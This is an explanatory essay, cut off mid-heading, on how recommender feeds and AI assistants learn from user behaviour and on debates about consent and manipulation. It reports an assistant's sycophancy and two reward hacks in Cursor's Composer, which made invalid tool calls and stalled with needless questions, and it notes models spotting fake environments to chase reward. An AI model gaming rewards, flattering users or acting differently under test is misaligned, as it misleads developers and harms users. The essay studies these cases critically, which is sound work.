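# The ethics of AI systems that learn from their users: consent, manipulation and drift

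## How feeds and assistants learn from what users do

A recommender feed, such as the "For You" page of TikTok or X, chooses which posts or videos each person sees. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, writes replies in conversation. The companies that run these systems record what people do with them, such as what they watch, like, correct or abandon, and use part of that record to adjust the systems. A recorded action used this way is a *behavioural signal*. *Engagement* is how much and how intensely people use a system, which companies measure by clicks, viewing time, replies or return visits.

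People disagree about when a company may let its systems learn from users. Some of the disagreement is moral, but much of it depends on how the systems work. Feeds and assistants work less alike than the phrase "learning from users" suggests.

### The recommender loop

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it publishes code for its feed. Its engineers released the code for the current system on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and X updated its description in May (X, 2026).

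When a user opens the app, the system first collects candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from other accounts on the platform. To find them, the system turns the user's past activity and every post into lists of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked or muted account.

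Next comes prediction. A model takes the user's recent history and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. Liking, replying and reposting are among them, and so are lingering over the post, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post. The system then combines the estimates into one score:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

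Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by an author who would otherwise appear repeatedly, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

The weights strongly affect which posts rank first. X's 2026 description gives their signs but not their sizes. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* relays figures that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found in a file from the 2023 code release. A like counted for half a retweet, and a reply for 27 retweets. Suppose a retweet has a weight of 1 and a user might see either of two invented posts. The first has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.027, or about 0.08. The second has a 2% chance of a like and a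 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.27, or 0.28. The second post ranks higher, though the user is five times less likely to like it. If quarrels draw replies, this weighting favors posts that start them, even if nobody at the company decided that it should.

Then the user reacts, and the reaction becomes training data. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes this half of the loop in detail for a recommendation system that ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, built into a product for other businesses. The system sends clicks and likes to one queue and the details of each request to another. A program pairs them to create training examples, each recording the situation, the item shown and whether the user clicked. A person may buy something days after first seeing it, so the system keeps the request details on disk until the action arrives. Ignored items vastly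 outnumber clicked ones, so ByteDance's engineers train on only a sample of the ignored items and correct the predictions afterwards to compensate.

Training on these examples adjusts the model so that its predictions fit what users did. The adjusted model then ranks the next batch of posts, and users' reactions to those posts become new training examples. Because the log holds reactions only to items that the system displayed, each ranking helps determine what later versions of the model can learn.

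### The assistant loop

To build an assistant, a company first trains a model on a very large body of text. It then trains the model further to make it useful in conversation. Developers call this stage post-training, and it can draw on users' reactions.

Users can rate an assistant's reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but most of what they reveal is implicit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several such signals: whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user comes back the following day. Someone who types "no, much shorter" has marked the previous reply as a failure without pressing a button. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* proposes using such follow-ups to rewrite the reply that disappointed the user, then training the model on the improved version.

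Training needs scores for many new replies that no user has seen, so developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how well a response will be rated. They then use its predictions in place of user ratings. Han and colleagues, for instance, trained a reward model on heart reactions to Meta's chatbot.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its assistant. The developers give the assistant a prompt, rate its responses using several reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. One signal is whether users like a response. Others are whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. As in the feed, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets. In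 April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of its *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI partly blames a change in the weights for the problem.

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks on the candidate version, has its own experts try it, and then tests it on a small number of users. If the company is satisfied, it releases the new version to everyone, and their conversations supply material for the next one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that repeated deployment and retraining is also standard practice for recommender systems. They think similar commercial incentives will probably push assistants the same way, since providers get user feedback for free but have to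 pay professional raters.

### Memory, periodic retraining and frequent updates

Behaviour can enter a system by three routes. They differ in who feels the effect, how soon, and whether anyone can undo it.

*Memory* is stored information about a user that an assistant reads in later conversations. Suppose someone mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a cake recipe in June. The assistant leaves out the almonds because it received a note about the allergy along with the question. The model itself has not changed since March. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to check his notes. The note affects only that user, who can delete it. X's feed does something similar. Its model reads the user's activity history at every request, so a single like can change the next screenful without any retraining.

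With periodic retraining, the company gathers feedback over weeks or months, trains the model on it, tests the result and releases it. This *weight update*, a change to the numbers that make up the model, can alter the assistant's behaviour for everyone, including people who never rated anything. It is also harder to reverse, because the company can go back to an earlier version of the whole model but cannot easily remove one thing the model learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that if an assistant retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete the document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

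Frequent weight updates follow the same principle but shorten the gap to hours or minutes. Liu and colleagues send changes from the training machines to the live system every few minutes. Because the whole model can take up several terabytes, they send only part of it each time. They most often send the numbers that represent particular users and items, and only those that training has just changed. They update the shared network that combines these numbers less often. They say they update so frequently because a person's interest in a topic can change from one minute to the next, unlike language, which barely changes over centuries.

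All three routes were in use in late 2026, but to different extents. Feeds have used frequent updates for years, while assistants usually rely on memory and periodic retraining. Transformer reported early in 2026 that developers freeze a frontier model's weights once they deploy it, so telling a chatbot that it did well does not change the model at that moment. Many assistants learn in steps between releases, and a thumbs-up given today may affect other users months later, through a different version. One exception is the coding assistant Cursor, which ships a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

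Memory and model training also have separate controls. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat stays out of both, but the settings for ordinary chats are in different menus, according to OpenAI's help pages. Turning off memory therefore doesn't turn off training. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. Even after a user opts out, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may send the entire conversation into training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic may also train on material that users submit through its thumbs buttons, according to its page *How do you use personal data in model training*.

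It is hard to establish what companies do with the conversations after that. They may train a model to imitate the text, use the rating as a reward, or do neither. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, complained of "very little transparency" on this point in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026).

### Tests, proxies and preferences

A company can compare two versions of a feed or an assistant with an *A/B test*, which randomly gives different users different versions. For example, half a million people might get a feed that favours longer videos while another half million keep the old one, and the company checks which group returns more often the next day. Because users are assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups most likely comes from the change. When OpenAI tests new models, it looks at thumbs ratings, which of two side-by-side replies people prefer, and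 patterns of use. An A/B test gives good evidence about the outcomes the company measures, but no evidence about other effects.

These systems rarely measure exactly what their makers want. Instead, they optimise a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A video site that uses minutes watched as a proxy for interest will count a person who fell asleep with the app open as interested. Han and colleagues describe the user reactions in their own work as practical proxies for satisfaction, which they do not claim to optimise directly. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system improves only the proxy, in a way its makers did not want, as when an assistant earns a thumbs-up by praising a bad essay.

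A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, and a *stated preference* is one that the person reports when asked. Someone who watches celebrity gossip until midnight but says in a survey that they would like to see less of it has revealed one preference and stated another. Feeds learn mostly from revealed preferences. A thumbs-up falls between the two, because the user is deliberately giving a judgement, but only on a single reply and in the moment.

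### How a learning system differs from a fixed product

Unlike a kettle, a system that learns from its users changes as people use it, and what one person does with it can change how it works for others.

People who use such a system are at once its customers, who pay for it or view advertisements, the source of the data that shapes its next version, and, in A/B tests, experimental subjects. Other arrangements combine some of these roles. A supermarket learns from its customers' purchases, and a drug trial has experimental subjects, though they know they are in a trial. A chatbot subscriber can rate a reply and be assigned to test an unreleased model on the same afternoon, and may not notice the assignment.

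Companies also replace the system that users agreed to use, often keeping the same name. By May 2025, a year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI had made five major updates aimed at its personality and helpfulness. Ordinary software also changes after purchase, but someone chooses each change, such as a redesigned menu. Training on feedback can make an assistant more flattering, or make a feed show angrier posts, without anyone choosing that result. *System drift* is a change in a system's behaviour that comes from learning from users and that nobody chose directly. Users may change too. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants or believes that is caused by using the system. If it happens, the system learns partly from behaviour it helped to produce.

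There are four competing views on when this is acceptable. The first is that learning from behaviour is the best way to give people what they want, instead of what designers guess they want. The second is that influence users cannot see wrongs them, even when it does them no measurable harm. The third is that learning from users is not wrong in itself, but training systems to maximise engagement or approval is. The fourth is that feeds and assistants should be treated like other products that can injure people, with their makers held to safety rules. People who hold these views disagree on six questions: whether behaviour shows what people value, how feedback changes the system, whether the system changes its users, whether unintended influence can be manipulation, whether consent to a changing system can be informed, and whether anyone can audit such a system.

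## The case for learning from what users do

A feed has to put something at the top, and an assistant has to answer in some tone and at some length. If these choices aren't based on users' behaviour, designers or paid raters will make them. People who defend learning from users usually begin with this point, and they think users know their own needs better than either group does.

### Users, designers and paid raters

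Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, made this case for feeds in *You and the Algorithm* (Clegg, 2021), answering critics who portrayed users as powerless victims of manipulative software. He compares a feed to a dinner that one partner shops for and the other cooks. The user chooses the friends, pages and groups, and the ranking system builds a feed from them. He contrasts this with a newspaper, whose editor picks one front page for everybody, while Facebook has "billions of front pages". He also asks where a Netflix viewer would start if the site listed its whole catalogue alphabetically.

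Alphabetical order would favour films beginning with A, just as a chronological feed favours people who post a lot. A company therefore has to make choices about ranking whether or not its system learns from users, and Clegg accepts that Facebook's decision makers set the parameters of its ranking. His analogy fits X's feed less well, because he was describing a feed made up mainly of accounts the user had chosen, whereas X's system also searches the rest of the platform for posts.

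The usual alternative to learning from an assistant's users is to pay annotators to compare replies to questions that someone else asked. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, by researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, argues that these ratings reflect the annotators' opinions in an unnatural situation. Real users know why they asked, and they often explain what went wrong. In a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, about 27% of user messages were second attempts with some feedback, while only about 1% were praise.

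A user's follow-up can even show which words in a reply were at fault. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The model calculates how likely each word of its reply was, then recalculates with the complaint included in its input. Words that become less likely are probably the ones the user disliked, and training makes the model use them less.

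Defenders also argue that learning from users helps people whose needs are unusual. The Meta and Johns Hopkins researchers examined 5,000 of the ChatGPT users and found that about 60% preferred expert-level answers, but 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. Half liked long replies and 36% liked short ones. An assistant that gives everyone long, expert-level answers will disappoint many of them. When the researchers trained a model on conversations from 1,268 users, it did better than one trained on a similar amount of material from ten. Using each user's history also made replies suit that user better. Another AI model, standing in for the user, gave most of these scores, though ten human participants also preferred the trained models' replies about 73% of the time.

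The same experiments show why a company can't simply do whatever users ask. Training on unfiltered feedback improved the model's score by 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points after the researchers filtered out low-quality material. The problems they list include harmful feedback and signals "misaligned with common expectations". A filter for the latter could easily remove the unusual wishes that defenders want these systems to serve. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) adds that a single message may give no reliable basis for a lasting change, or may justify one only under certain conditions. Someone who asks for a shorter answer while standing at a bus stop may not want shorter answers in general.

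Behaviour can also mislead in more ordinary ways. Reason's *In Defense of Algorithms* praises recommendations that spare the writer from searching through romance novels to find a book, but the writer also admits that Netflix kept suggesting Korean dramas after a mother-in-law had borrowed the account for a month.

### Choices and "true" preferences

Economists have argued about a similar problem for decades. According to a book review on the LSE's blog, they have traditionally judged whether people are better off by how far they get what they prefer. Economists commonly infer those preferences from what people choose, and call them revealed preferences. Behavioural economics made this harder by showing that choices shift with the way the options are presented. If a person takes the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is, it is unclear which they prefer.

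Many behavioural economists answer by trying to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this assumes a perfectly rational person trapped inside the real one. They see no good psychological reason to believe in this inner person. Their argument also raises a problem for anyone who says that users don't "really" want the videos they watch in their feeds. Such critics need some way of knowing what users do want, and may just be substituting their own taste.

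In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden instead defends consumer sovereignty, roughly the idea that people should decide for themselves what to buy, even if they have no coherent preferences for the market to satisfy. He gives most weight to the opportunity to choose, which he puts before welfare in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. The LSE reviewer found Sugden's criticism of "true" preferences valuable but was not convinced that opportunity should replace them.

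Someone who accepts Sugden's argument could still doubt that it applies to feeds. The argument defends a person's freedom to choose, while a feed uses past choices to decide which options the person sees next. It supports letting people switch or adjust feeds more directly than it supports learning from their clicks.

### Cursor's coding assistant

Cursor's engineers have explained in unusual detail how they train their product on its users' behaviour. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*) and has since renamed the product Grok Build.

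The engineers first used the method on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on which suggestions people accept. "RL" is reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher numerical reward. Suppose the engineers want Tab to make a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is:

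0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so below that the model does better by offering nothing. The real reward is more complicated but works on the same principle.

The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so for the same amount of work programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before, with a fifth fewer interruptions. In this case, learning from behaviour led a product to show people less, because the engineers had penalised unwanted suggestions.

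Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Cursor trains Composer mostly in simulated sessions, which it makes as realistic as it can. But the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that public tests of coding ability often track real usefulness only loosely. One reason is that real programmers write short requests. In tasks that Cursor took from its own engineers' work, the median request was 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests.

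Jackson and colleagues say that the computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person using it is much harder. A model may also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano of Cursor said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell when an environment is fake and then try tricks to get a better reward.

Simulated users are improving, though. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains them on real conversations, including some in which people explained why they had sent each message. *UserRL* (2025) reports that assistants trained with simulated users also did well with real ones in some evaluations. If simulated users keep improving, companies will have less reason to train assistants through interactions with the public.

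For now, Cursor does both. Each five-hour cycle starts with billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from people's use of the current Composer. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and releases the result if automated tests show that nothing has become significantly worse. Because the cycle is short, the feedback is about almost the same version that the engineers are training. With older feedback, they would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

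In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the assistant's code stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and replies came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If the percentages are relative, and 10% of follow-ups were dissatisfied before, about 9.7% would be afterwards. Few users would notice that, but a company that can release several versions a day may accumulate many such gains.

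### Two reward hacks

The same post describes two cases of reward hacking. In the first, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A tool call is a request, written in a set format, to do something such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a hard task has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call incurs no penalty. The engineers fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. They don't say how they discovered the problem.

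In the second, less obvious case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by not writing any. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward had no point at which asking another question scored worse than making an edit. The share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if the engineers hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

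Jackson and colleagues think live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but in live training each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving.

That holds only if the report reaches someone. Broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have recorded the failure. The engineers noticed the needless questions because a number they happened to be watching fell. Their argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both hacks were possible because it didn't.

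### When nothing crashes

Programmers at least can tell that an assistant has failed them when the program crashes, a test fails or a colleague rejects the change, however pleasant the conversation was. Even this check may be weakening. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes verification as the emerging bottleneck in AI-powered software development. Code can stay in a project because it works or because nobody has read it, and Cursor's measure would count both as success. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring clearer feedback because users will judge a finished result, but that depends on users being able to judge it.

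Flattery offers no such check. Suppose an assistant tells someone that a weak business plan is excellent, and the pleased user presses thumbs-up. Three months later a bank refuses the loan, but the user blames the bank, so the only feedback the company receives is the thumbs-up. Some flattery is bad enough to be obvious, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but milder flattery could survive many rounds of training without a complaint.

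A compulsive feed is similar, because a person who can't stop scrolling supplies the same data as a satisfied one. In February 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms deliberately addict and harm children. He argued that people want to use Instagram more because it is valuable (Axios, *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations*, 2026). The plaintiff's lawyer asked whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg answered (Fortune, 2026). Either explanation could be right for a given user, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of minutes they spend.

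### Better measures and user controls

Defenders reply that companies can measure better things than time spent. Cursor moved in this direction by measuring whether code stays in a project, which is a slower and more demanding test than whether someone accepted a suggestion. Clegg writes that Facebook surveys people about which posts were worth their time and favours posts likely to pass that test. In 2018, he says, Facebook also began promoting posts from friends and family over those from pages. By his account, the change cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day and helped reduce the company's value by billions of dollars. If so, Facebook was willing, at least once, to give up a lot of engagement for something it considered better.

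Later evidence is less favorable to Meta. At the trial, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. The Daily Journal reported that Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. Asked about older goals to increase it, he said "we changed that", according to Good Morning America. Yet on its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Meta credited a new ranking update with raising Instagram sessions by 0.15%, according to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*. More sessions may well mean happier users, but a company that reports them to investors has a reason to keep pursuing them regardless of what its surveys find.

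The other part of the reply is to let people correct the system. Clegg wanted users to be able to "talk back to the algorithm" in a calmer moment, and Facebook had already added a list of favourite accounts and an easier way to switch to a chronological feed. In October 2026 it went further with Your Algorithm, a set of controls for its main feed and short videos (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that people can add or remove interests by typing to a chatbot.

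A response to Clegg in Tech Policy Press dismissed the "myth of the empowered user", objecting that he assumes everyone can make rational, informed decisions. Clegg conceded that users have limited insight into why they see what they see, and that the switch to a chronological feed had been hard to find. Controls like Your Algorithm answer part of this objection, because users can ask for fewer gambling videos without knowing how ranking works. But users still have to notice that something is wrong. And if someone makes that request and then lingers over the next gambling video, the company has to decide which counts for more.

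## The case that hidden influence wrongs the user

A user who asks for fewer gambling videos but lingers over the next one will probably never find out which signal the company followed. Some philosophers and legal scholars think this concealment matters more than whether the company chose well. They argue that a company that steers people by hidden means interferes with their ability to make up their own minds, and that this wrongs them even if they suffer no measurable harm.

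### What makes influence manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Some of these weaknesses are common to nearly everyone, such as the tendency to follow the crowd, and others are personal, such as a particular fear or an unpaid bill. Influence is covert if people are unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what had affected their decision.

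*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. She can persuade them by arguing that long summer evenings bring more customers and so more commission, or by offering overtime pay. She can also coerce them by threatening to fire anyone who refuses. In each case the staff know what she is doing and can explain afterwards why they stayed. But if she makes that threat without the power to fire anyone, and the staff don't know this, she has manipulated them.

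Influence can be manipulative even when it is truthful and leaves the person better off. Suppose someone loves martinis but ought not to drink. If friends parade martinis in front of them, the temptation is in plain view, and the person still makes the decision if they give in. Now suppose other friends, knowing the person worries about gaining weight, secretly agree to post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person stays sober. Susser and colleagues count only the second group as manipulators.

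Susser and colleagues think the second group has damaged the person's autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions. An autonomous person can think a choice through and, on reflection, endorse the reasons for it. Nobody has to examine every choice this way, but they should be able to if asked. People who can't see what is influencing them also tend to look after themselves less well, so they may lose money or sleep. Susser and colleagues treat those losses as a result of the deeper harm to autonomy.

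Many readers will feel that the friends who posted the articles did nothing wrong. Susser and colleagues reply that manipulation always does some harm but that a large enough benefit can justify it, for example when it is the only way to save a life. To explain the harm, they describe someone whose lifelong bad habit disappears overnight. That person would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about the cause.

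This explains why people would usually rather know about hidden influence, but it doesn't show that the harm is large. A feed that secretly switched to calmer videos after midnight might give its users an extra hour's sleep but leave them slightly less able to explain why they spent their evenings as they did. Susser and colleagues offer no way to weigh that loss against the extra sleep. The company could avoid the problem by telling users about the change.

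### The rearranged cafeteria

People are especially likely to miss influence that reaches them through familiar technology. Susser's *Invisible Influence* borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Heidegger: someone using a hammer attends to the nail and examines the hammer only if it stops working. Designers usually want their products to go unnoticed in the same way, because people care about their messages and videos rather than their phones. But people who have stopped noticing an app are also unlikely to think about how it selects and arranges what they see.

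The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people in a cafeteria tend to take whatever food is at eye level, and suggested putting the healthy dishes there. They call this a *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria were different for every person who walked in. That would be hard to do with real food, but websites and apps routinely change what they show from one user to the next.

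A defender of feeds can answer that a feed has to put something at the top, just as a cafeteria has to put its food somewhere. If all design influences choice, it seems unfair to single out designs that learn.

Susser and colleagues accept that nobody chooses free of influence, but argue that people can usually guess roughly what is influencing them and allow for it. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet knows that health officials put it there to discourage smoking. If it emerged that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require the same pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the smoker's guess would be wrong and the public could fairly complain of a trick. They also distinguish online manipulation from broad social pressures, such as telling girls that technical careers don't suit them. Online manipulators use information about a particular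 person, and those who profit are easy to identify.

An influence isn't acceptable just because some influence is unavoidable. A doctor has to choose some words to deliver a diagnosis, but doesn't have to choose misleading ones. This point is less helpful for sorting acceptable ordinary designs from unacceptable ones. Susser and colleagues consider even the original cafeteria plausibly manipulative, since it steers diners toward salad without their noticing, yet few people would strongly object to it.

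Their two papers also differ on what manipulation requires. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* makes exploiting a weakness part of the definition, while in *Online Manipulation* deliberate concealment is, strictly speaking, enough, and exploitation is only the usual method. Others, including Spencer (2020) in *The Problem of Online Manipulation* and Klenk (2021) in *(Online) manipulation*, don't require concealment. Suppose an assistant works out that a user is a beginner and gives simpler explanations, and its makers choose not to mention this. The influence is hidden but doesn't exploit a weakness. Calling it manipulation seems wrong, which is a reason to prefer the definition that includes exploitation.

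### Hypernudges and surveillance capitalism

In *'Hypernudge'* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung gave that name to nudges that keep adjusting to each person. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps leaves drivers free to ignore its directions, but if they miss a turn, it works out a new route from where they are.

A *hypernudge* readjusts people's choices in response to what they do and what is happening around them. It sends data back to the company, which can store it and use it for other purposes. It also takes account of trends across the whole population, so a feed can guess a new user's weaknesses from people who behaved similarly. Yeung is also concerned about scale. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people.

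Constant readjustment isn't objectionable in itself, as Google Maps shows. The driver chose the destination and will know on arrival whether the directions were good. With a video feed, the company sets the goal, which may be more viewing time, and the user sees only the next video.

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, thinks steering people has become the business itself. In an essay published by Nesta, a British innovation charity, she writes that "the goal now is to automate us". She is closely associated with the term *surveillance capitalism*, although Lipartito (2021) writes that by most accounts John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney coined it. In the Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), Zuboff says that Google learned to collect more behavioural data than it needed to run its services, used the surplus to predict what people would do,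 and sold the predictions to advertisers. As companies competed to predict better, she says, they found that they had to intervene in people's behaviour, and learned to "tune, herd, and condition" people towards profitable outcomes.

Collecting and predicting are easier to establish than steering. A feed that shows football to a football fan has predicted well but may not have changed what the fan wants or does. It is also hard to say which data is surplus, because a record of someone pausing over a video can both improve the next recommendation and help sell advertising. Susser and colleagues share many of Zuboff's concerns but find surveillance capitalism too broad an idea for picking out particular abuses.

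### A feed that learns about late nights

Suppose a teacher normally closes a video app at eleven. On a few bad nights she is still scrolling at one in the morning, and she lingers on videos of strangers describing frightening medical symptoms, which she skips during the day. The app records what she watches, when and for how long, and its model learns that she is likely to finish these videos after midnight. The next time she opens the app at that hour, three of them are near the top, and she stays for another forty minutes. The data from those forty minutes strengthens the model's prediction about her and about other people who behave like her.

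Zuboff would object first to the recording, because the company claimed the teacher's sleepless nights as its raw material. For Susser and colleagues, recording and predicting only make manipulation possible. In their view, the app wrongs her when it uses its prediction to arrange her choices at the hour when she is least able to judge them, and she can't tell. They give the similar example of a psychiatrist who advertises to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst.

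In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Susser and colleagues have no doubt that timing adverts to such moments would be manipulative. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that it targeted adverts this way.

On this account, it doesn't matter whether the teacher would have stayed up anyway, because the objection is to interference with how she decides. Susser and colleagues can therefore criticise a practice without proof that it changed anyone's behaviour, and outsiders can rarely get such proof. They ask whether a reasonable person should expect the practice to manipulate people.

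The charge depends on the app exploiting her tiredness. People may simply enjoy different things at night, and if she had lingered over piano music, the same learning would look like good service. Viewing times alone aren't enough to tell whether the app exploited her tiredness or served her tastes. The definition also requires intent, which may be missing if nobody at the company knew what the model had learned.

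The charge of hidden influence also doesn't cover everything that keeps the teacher watching. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, says that infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations all exploit cognitive biases, but anyone can see that autoplay has started the next video. Susser and colleagues consider a similar feature of Uber's app, which gives drivers their next ride before they have finished the current one. They think drivers may feel pressured by it but probably not tricked. The teacher can't see, however, why the app chose that video at that hour.

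### Why learning makes it worse

A television channel can also show alarming health adverts at one in the morning to target people who can't sleep. But every viewer sees the same advert, so people can recognise the trick, complain about it to each other and learn to ignore it.

A learning feed can find a weakness particular to the teacher, one she may not know she has. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow argued that people hide their weaknesses, and that few would-be manipulators therefore know enough about enough people to exploit those weaknesses often. Susser and colleagues think that easily collected data has removed this limit. If the teacher resists by skipping the symptom videos, the model can also learn from that and show her videos of house fires instead. Because other people see different feeds, they are less likely to notice the pattern and warn her.

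Spencer suggests that the main objection to online manipulation is that it happens online, not that it is manipulative. He would rather treat it as another reason for general data protection law than regulate manipulation directly. That fits the comparison with television, since a channel's motives may be no better than an app's, but the channel knows much less about each viewer.

### What users already know

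Most people who use a video app know that it picks videos for them, but its influence may still be hidden. Susser and colleagues argue that people need to know who is influencing them, how and why. They argue that a short notice will leave out too much of this and a full one will overwhelm the reader. This also makes it doubtful that clicking "agree" amounts to informed consent.

This reply sets a higher standard than Susser and colleagues apply to cigarette packets, where a rough understanding is enough. Someone who thinks "this app shows me whatever keeps me watching" has a fairly good rough understanding of a feed, so the objection holds for much everyday personalisation. It is weaker in the teacher's case, because she probably assumes the app shows her things she likes, which would mislead her about why the symptom videos are there. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may come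 in degrees, so they could treat the two cases differently.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that people can keep their autonomy even when manipulated. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app called Breakthrough to free herself from social convention. The app reminds her of her goals and prompts her to question them. She drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon and, on reflection, endorses all of it. Klenk and Hancock consider her autonomous but feel that the app has manipulated her.

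The example isn't decisive. Cordula knows what the app is for and uses it for that reason, so Susser and colleagues could deny that it manipulates her. But Klenk and Hancock also conclude that researchers need evidence, not just a definition, to show that these technologies reduce autonomy. That seems right. If asked, the teacher might say she knows exactly why she watches the videos and doesn't mind.

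Susser mostly recommends openness. He wants designers to let people see how a system is influencing them, even if this makes it less smooth to use, and companies to disclose its purpose and methods. He would also hold them to a strict duty of care. The app could, for instance, display "You often watch these after midnight" above the teacher's symptom videos. If the influence is wrong because it is concealed, that line would remove most of the wrong, and the videos would be like the martinis that friends parade in plain view. But the teacher might stay up just as late and be just as tired. Anyone who thinks she would still have a complaint must be objecting to something besides concealment, such as the goal the company trained the app to pursue.

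## The case that the training objective is at fault

Even if the video app told the teacher why symptom videos appear after midnight, its reward would still rise when she kept watching, and training would still strengthen whatever kept her there. Several researchers, mostly computer scientists, think this training objective is at fault. If a system's reward depends on how people react, and its choices can alter how they react, it can earn more reward by changing the people, even when nobody hides anything or means any harm.

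### A reward for changing the user

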